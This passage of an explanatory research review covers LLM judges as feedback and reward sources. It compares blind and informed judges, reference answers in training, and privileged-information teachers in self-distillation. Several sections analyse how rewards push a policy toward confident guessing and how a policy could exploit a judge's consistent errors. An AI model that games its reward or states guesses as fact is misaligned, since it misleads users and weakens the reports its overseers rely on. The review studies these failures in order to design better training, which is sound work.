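The experiment used IFEval, a set of instructions with constraints on things like length and format that a program can check. Two models revised 1,080 of their own responses, which had to satisfy 1,664 constraints in total. The blind judge saw only the response, while the informed judge also saw the instruction. In another condition, the models were only told to revise, and in the last, they received a perfect list of failures from the checking program. The researchers repeated the experiment with one of the models on HaluEval QA and GSM8K, where the perfect feedback indicated only whether the answer was wrong.

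| Feedback | IFEval constraints passed | HaluEval answers correct | GSM8K answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Blind judge | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Only told to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Informed judge | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Perfect feedback | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On IFEval, the blind judge's feedback was worse than no feedback. Given that feedback, the models fixed 90 failed constraints but broke 331 that they had satisfied. When only told to revise, they fixed 98 and broke 56. The judge had wrongly complained about 185 of the 331 broken constraints, and the models broke the other 146 while editing something else. Repeating the process on 300 responses lowered the pass rate each time, from 85% to 73%, then 71% and 68%.

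Hiding the whole task from the judge is an extreme case, but the pass rate still fell by 8 points when Kumar and colleagues removed only the constraints from the user's request shown to the judge. In practice, the judge could easily lack the constraints if a company puts its formatting rules in a system prompt and doesn't give them to the judge.

When the judge could see the instruction, its feedback no longer did harm on IFEval, but results were only slightly better than with a simple request to revise, and the difference could be noise. On GSM8K, the informed judge's feedback still made results slightly worse, though the simple request did much more damage. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model can check a formatting rule by rereading the instruction, whereas asking it to revise a finished calculation may just prompt it to change a correct answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 worked better as the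 informed judge than Gemini 2.5 Flash, the judge in the table, and its feedback improved results on all three datasets by 6 to 16 points.

These figures can't be used to predict how the same judge would affect training. A model revising its response may act on every false complaint, whereas in group-based training the same false complaint about all eight rollouts would cancel out. But a bad revision spoils one response, while a small but consistent bias in training can add up over thousands of updates.

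### Training with and without a reference answer

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* compares informed and blind judges in training more directly. The researchers trained a Qwen3-1.7B policy on 3,000 mathematics problems whose answers, such as equations, are hard for a program to check. The judge reasoned about each solution before scoring it, either with or without the reference answer. The strongest judge was a Qwen3-32B model trained on 18,774 of this policy's own solutions, labeled by gpt-oss-120b.

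The table shows the policy's average score on five mathematics competitions after training. It started at 35.2.

| Judge | Without the reference | With the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.8 | 40.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 41.9 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained as a judge | 43.4 | 43.2 |

The reference raised accuracy on a fixed test by 16 points for the untrained 32-billion-parameter judge and by 10 points, to 92%, for the trained one. But giving these judges the reference made little difference to the policies trained against them. Only the weakest judge produced a better policy on these competitions when it had the reference, and differences of a point or two on such tests can easily be noise.

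One possible reason is that random errors mostly slow learning down. If a judge gives the wrong verdict with probability e, regardless of whether the solution is right, then the average reward for a correct solution exceeds the reward for a wrong one by:

(1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e

At 82% accuracy the gap is 0.64, and at 92% it is 0.84. Both push the policy in the right direction, and training may have been long enough for the policy with the weaker signal to catch up. This would not hold if the judge made consistent errors that the policy could learn to exploit. The judge without references also had some outside help, because it had learned from a stronger model's labels.

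Wang's results suggest that the answer key matters more when the judge is weak. Using the key to reward a 1.5-billion-parameter policy raised its accuracy by 5.4 percentage points, while none of the judges without the key produced a detectable gain. For the 0.5-billion-parameter policy, the key didn't produce a detectable gain either. The key may also matter more on hard problems. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports that a reward without references improved Qwen3-1.7B even on 1,758 training problems that the model mostly failed, but by less than the answer key did.

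A reference is little use to a judge that can't apply it. In another experiment in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, three verifiers checked a larger policy's answers against the same kind of reference. The policy's average score rose from 13.3 to 31.8 with gpt-oss-120b as the verifier and to 16.3 with a rule-based program, but fell to 9.5 with a specially trained 1.5-billion-parameter verifier. That small verifier had agreed with people on 83% of a set of test cases, compared with 6% for the program. This test was unfair to the program because it used only cases where the program disagreed with a strong model, but it is another example of a fixed test failing to predict training results.

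The judge also improved the policy more when it had been trained on that policy's own solutions. Training the 32-billion-parameter judge on solutions from other models made it more accurate on new solutions from those models, but the policy trained with that judge reached only 41.1 or 40.4, slightly below the 41.9 reached with an untrained judge. When the judge was trained on the policy's own solutions, the policy reached 43.4.

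The same paper gives some evidence about showing a judge other responses during training. For general chat requests, a Qwen3-1.7B model judged its own rollouts one at a time, in pairs or in groups of three. On hard prompts from Arena-Hard, the trained policy's win rate was 5.3% with single responses, 8.5% with pairs and 10.1% with groups of three, compared with 6.4% before training. On AlpacaEval, pairs did best, with a length-corrected win rate of 43.9% against 40.1% for single responses. Larger groups required many more judge calls, so the gain may come partly from the extra compute. Language models judged both benchmarks, so these scores need the same caution as those of the misleading policies.

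### When the judge knows what the policy can't

An accurate judge may reward the policy for stating a fact it could not have known. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines an honest policy as one that only gives answers that are most likely based on its own information. If a town library opened in 1913 but the policy has read only about the library's 1911 grant, it might honestly answer 1911 by that definition. A judge with the town's records would give that answer no reward, but would reward a lucky guess of 1913.

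Suppose the policy can't search and gives 1913 a 40% probability of being the correct date, higher than any other date. It can state 1913 as a fact or answer "I don't know." If a correct date scores 1 and anything else scores 0, stating 1913 scores 0.4 on average and "I don't know" scores 0. Guessing would still score higher on average if the probability were only 5%.

Suppose three of the eight rollouts state 1913, three state 1911 and two admit doubt. The mean reward is 0.375, so the admissions get an advantage of −0.375, the same as the wrong guesses. The policy may also learn that this library opened in 1913, but only a habit of guessing will carry over to questions about other towns' libraries.

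Now suppose that a wrong date costs the policy c points and an admission of doubt earns a. A guess that is right with probability p pays only if

p − c(1 − p) > a, or p > (a + c) / (1 + c)

If a wrong answer is penalized by 1 point and admitting doubt scores 0, the policy does better by guessing only when it is more than 50% sure. A guess with a 40% chance of being right now scores 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average, so admitting doubt is better. In the group of eight, wrong guesses get −1 and admissions of doubt get 0.

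Giving the policy a search tool closes the gap more directly. Suppose that, like the judge in the earlier example, the policy finds the right page in 80% of searches and reads it correctly 95% of the time. If the search fails, the policy can still guess or admit doubt.

| What the policy does | Average reward, no penalty | Average reward, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses from memory | 0.40 | −0.20 |
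| Admits doubt | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Searches, then guesses if that fails | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Searches, then admits doubt if that fails | 0.76 | 0.72 |

When the judge can search, the policy earns far more reward by looking up the date than by guessing from memory. Without the penalty, however, its best option after a failed search is still to guess. With both the judge's search and the penalty, the best strategy is to search and admit doubt if the search fails.

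A penalty of c = 3 would suppress many useful answers, because the policy should then abstain unless an answer is more than 75% likely to be correct. If all eight rollouts express doubt, every advantage is zero, so training does not push the policy to start searching. The penalty should apply only to claims the judge finds to be wrong, not to those it can't confirm.

### Giving the information to a teacher instead

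Even a perfectly informed judge can't help if none of the eight rollouts gives the right date, because they all get the same score. *Beyond Post-Hoc Rewards* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that rewards given afterwards can only reinforce reasoning the model has already produced. The alternative is to give the extra information to a teacher, which shows the policy what to write.

Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, examined one such method, on-policy self-distillation. The policy, called the student, writes a solution to a mathematics problem. The teacher is a frozen copy of the same model that also has a worked solution. At each point in the student's text, the teacher gives a probability for every possible next token, and training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's:

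loss = average over n of D(p_T(· | x, y*, ŷ_<n) ‖ p_S(· | x, ŷ_<n))

Here x is the problem, y* is the worked solution, ŷ_<n is what the student wrote before token n, and D measures how far apart the two distributions are. A judge typically gives one score for a whole response, so the policy must learn by trial and error which changes improve the response. The teacher instead gives a target for every token, including ones the student would rarely have chosen.

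The worked solution helped the teachers solve problems. On problems that the models had failed 12 times in a row, it raised the teachers' accuracy from 0–3% to 41–64%, depending on the model's size. When teachers had to continue from a student's mistake, they reached a valid solution 75–89% of the time with the worked solution and 49–66% of the time without it.

But the worked solution didn't make the teachers good at spotting mistakes. When Qiu and Agarwal asked them whether a partial solution was correct so far, teachers with the worked solution flagged only 13.0–25.5% of the faulty ones, and the two larger models flagged fewer than they did without it. Unreadable replies counted as errors, which made the results look somewhat worse. So a model can use a solution to get the right answer without noticing someone else's mistake. References helped the judges in the previous experiments much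 more, perhaps because those judges were assessing complete solutions and could compare the final answers.

The students often learned just as much from a teacher that wasn't given the solution. The largest gains came when the teacher used Qwen3's thinking mode and the student didn't. After 100 updates, students whose teachers were given only the problem were ahead of those whose teachers also had the solution, by 15.2 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 8.6 points for the 8-billion-parameter model. For the smallest model, the difference was within the margin of error. Qiu and Agarwal call this "reasoning arbitrage" because the gain seems to come from the teacher's thinking mode rather than the solution.

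Giving the teacher the solution can still help if the method filters the teacher's signal. When both student and teacher used thinking mode, standard self-distillation lowered the students' scores by 1.9 to 3.6 points. Purified OPSD, a variant that discounts signals coming only from the solution, raised them by 0.7 to 1.9 points. In this setting, a teacher without the solution would start out identical to the student and provide no training signal, so the improvement is evidence that the solution was useful.

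Filtering matters because a teacher can also train a student to guess. If the teacher has the library's history page, it will assign a high probability to "1913" after "the library opened in". A student without the page can learn to state that date confidently with no evidence for it. Unlike a judge, the teacher can encourage this even if the student would never have guessed 1913 by itself.

Yang and colleagues address this by giving more weight to the teacher's reasoning when it earns a high reward and when the student could plausibly have produced it from its own input. They train models to represent text, images and video for search, which is quite a different task. On a benchmark of 78 such tasks, the method raised the overall score by 3.2 points for a 2-billion-parameter model and 3.3 points for a 7-billion-parameter model.
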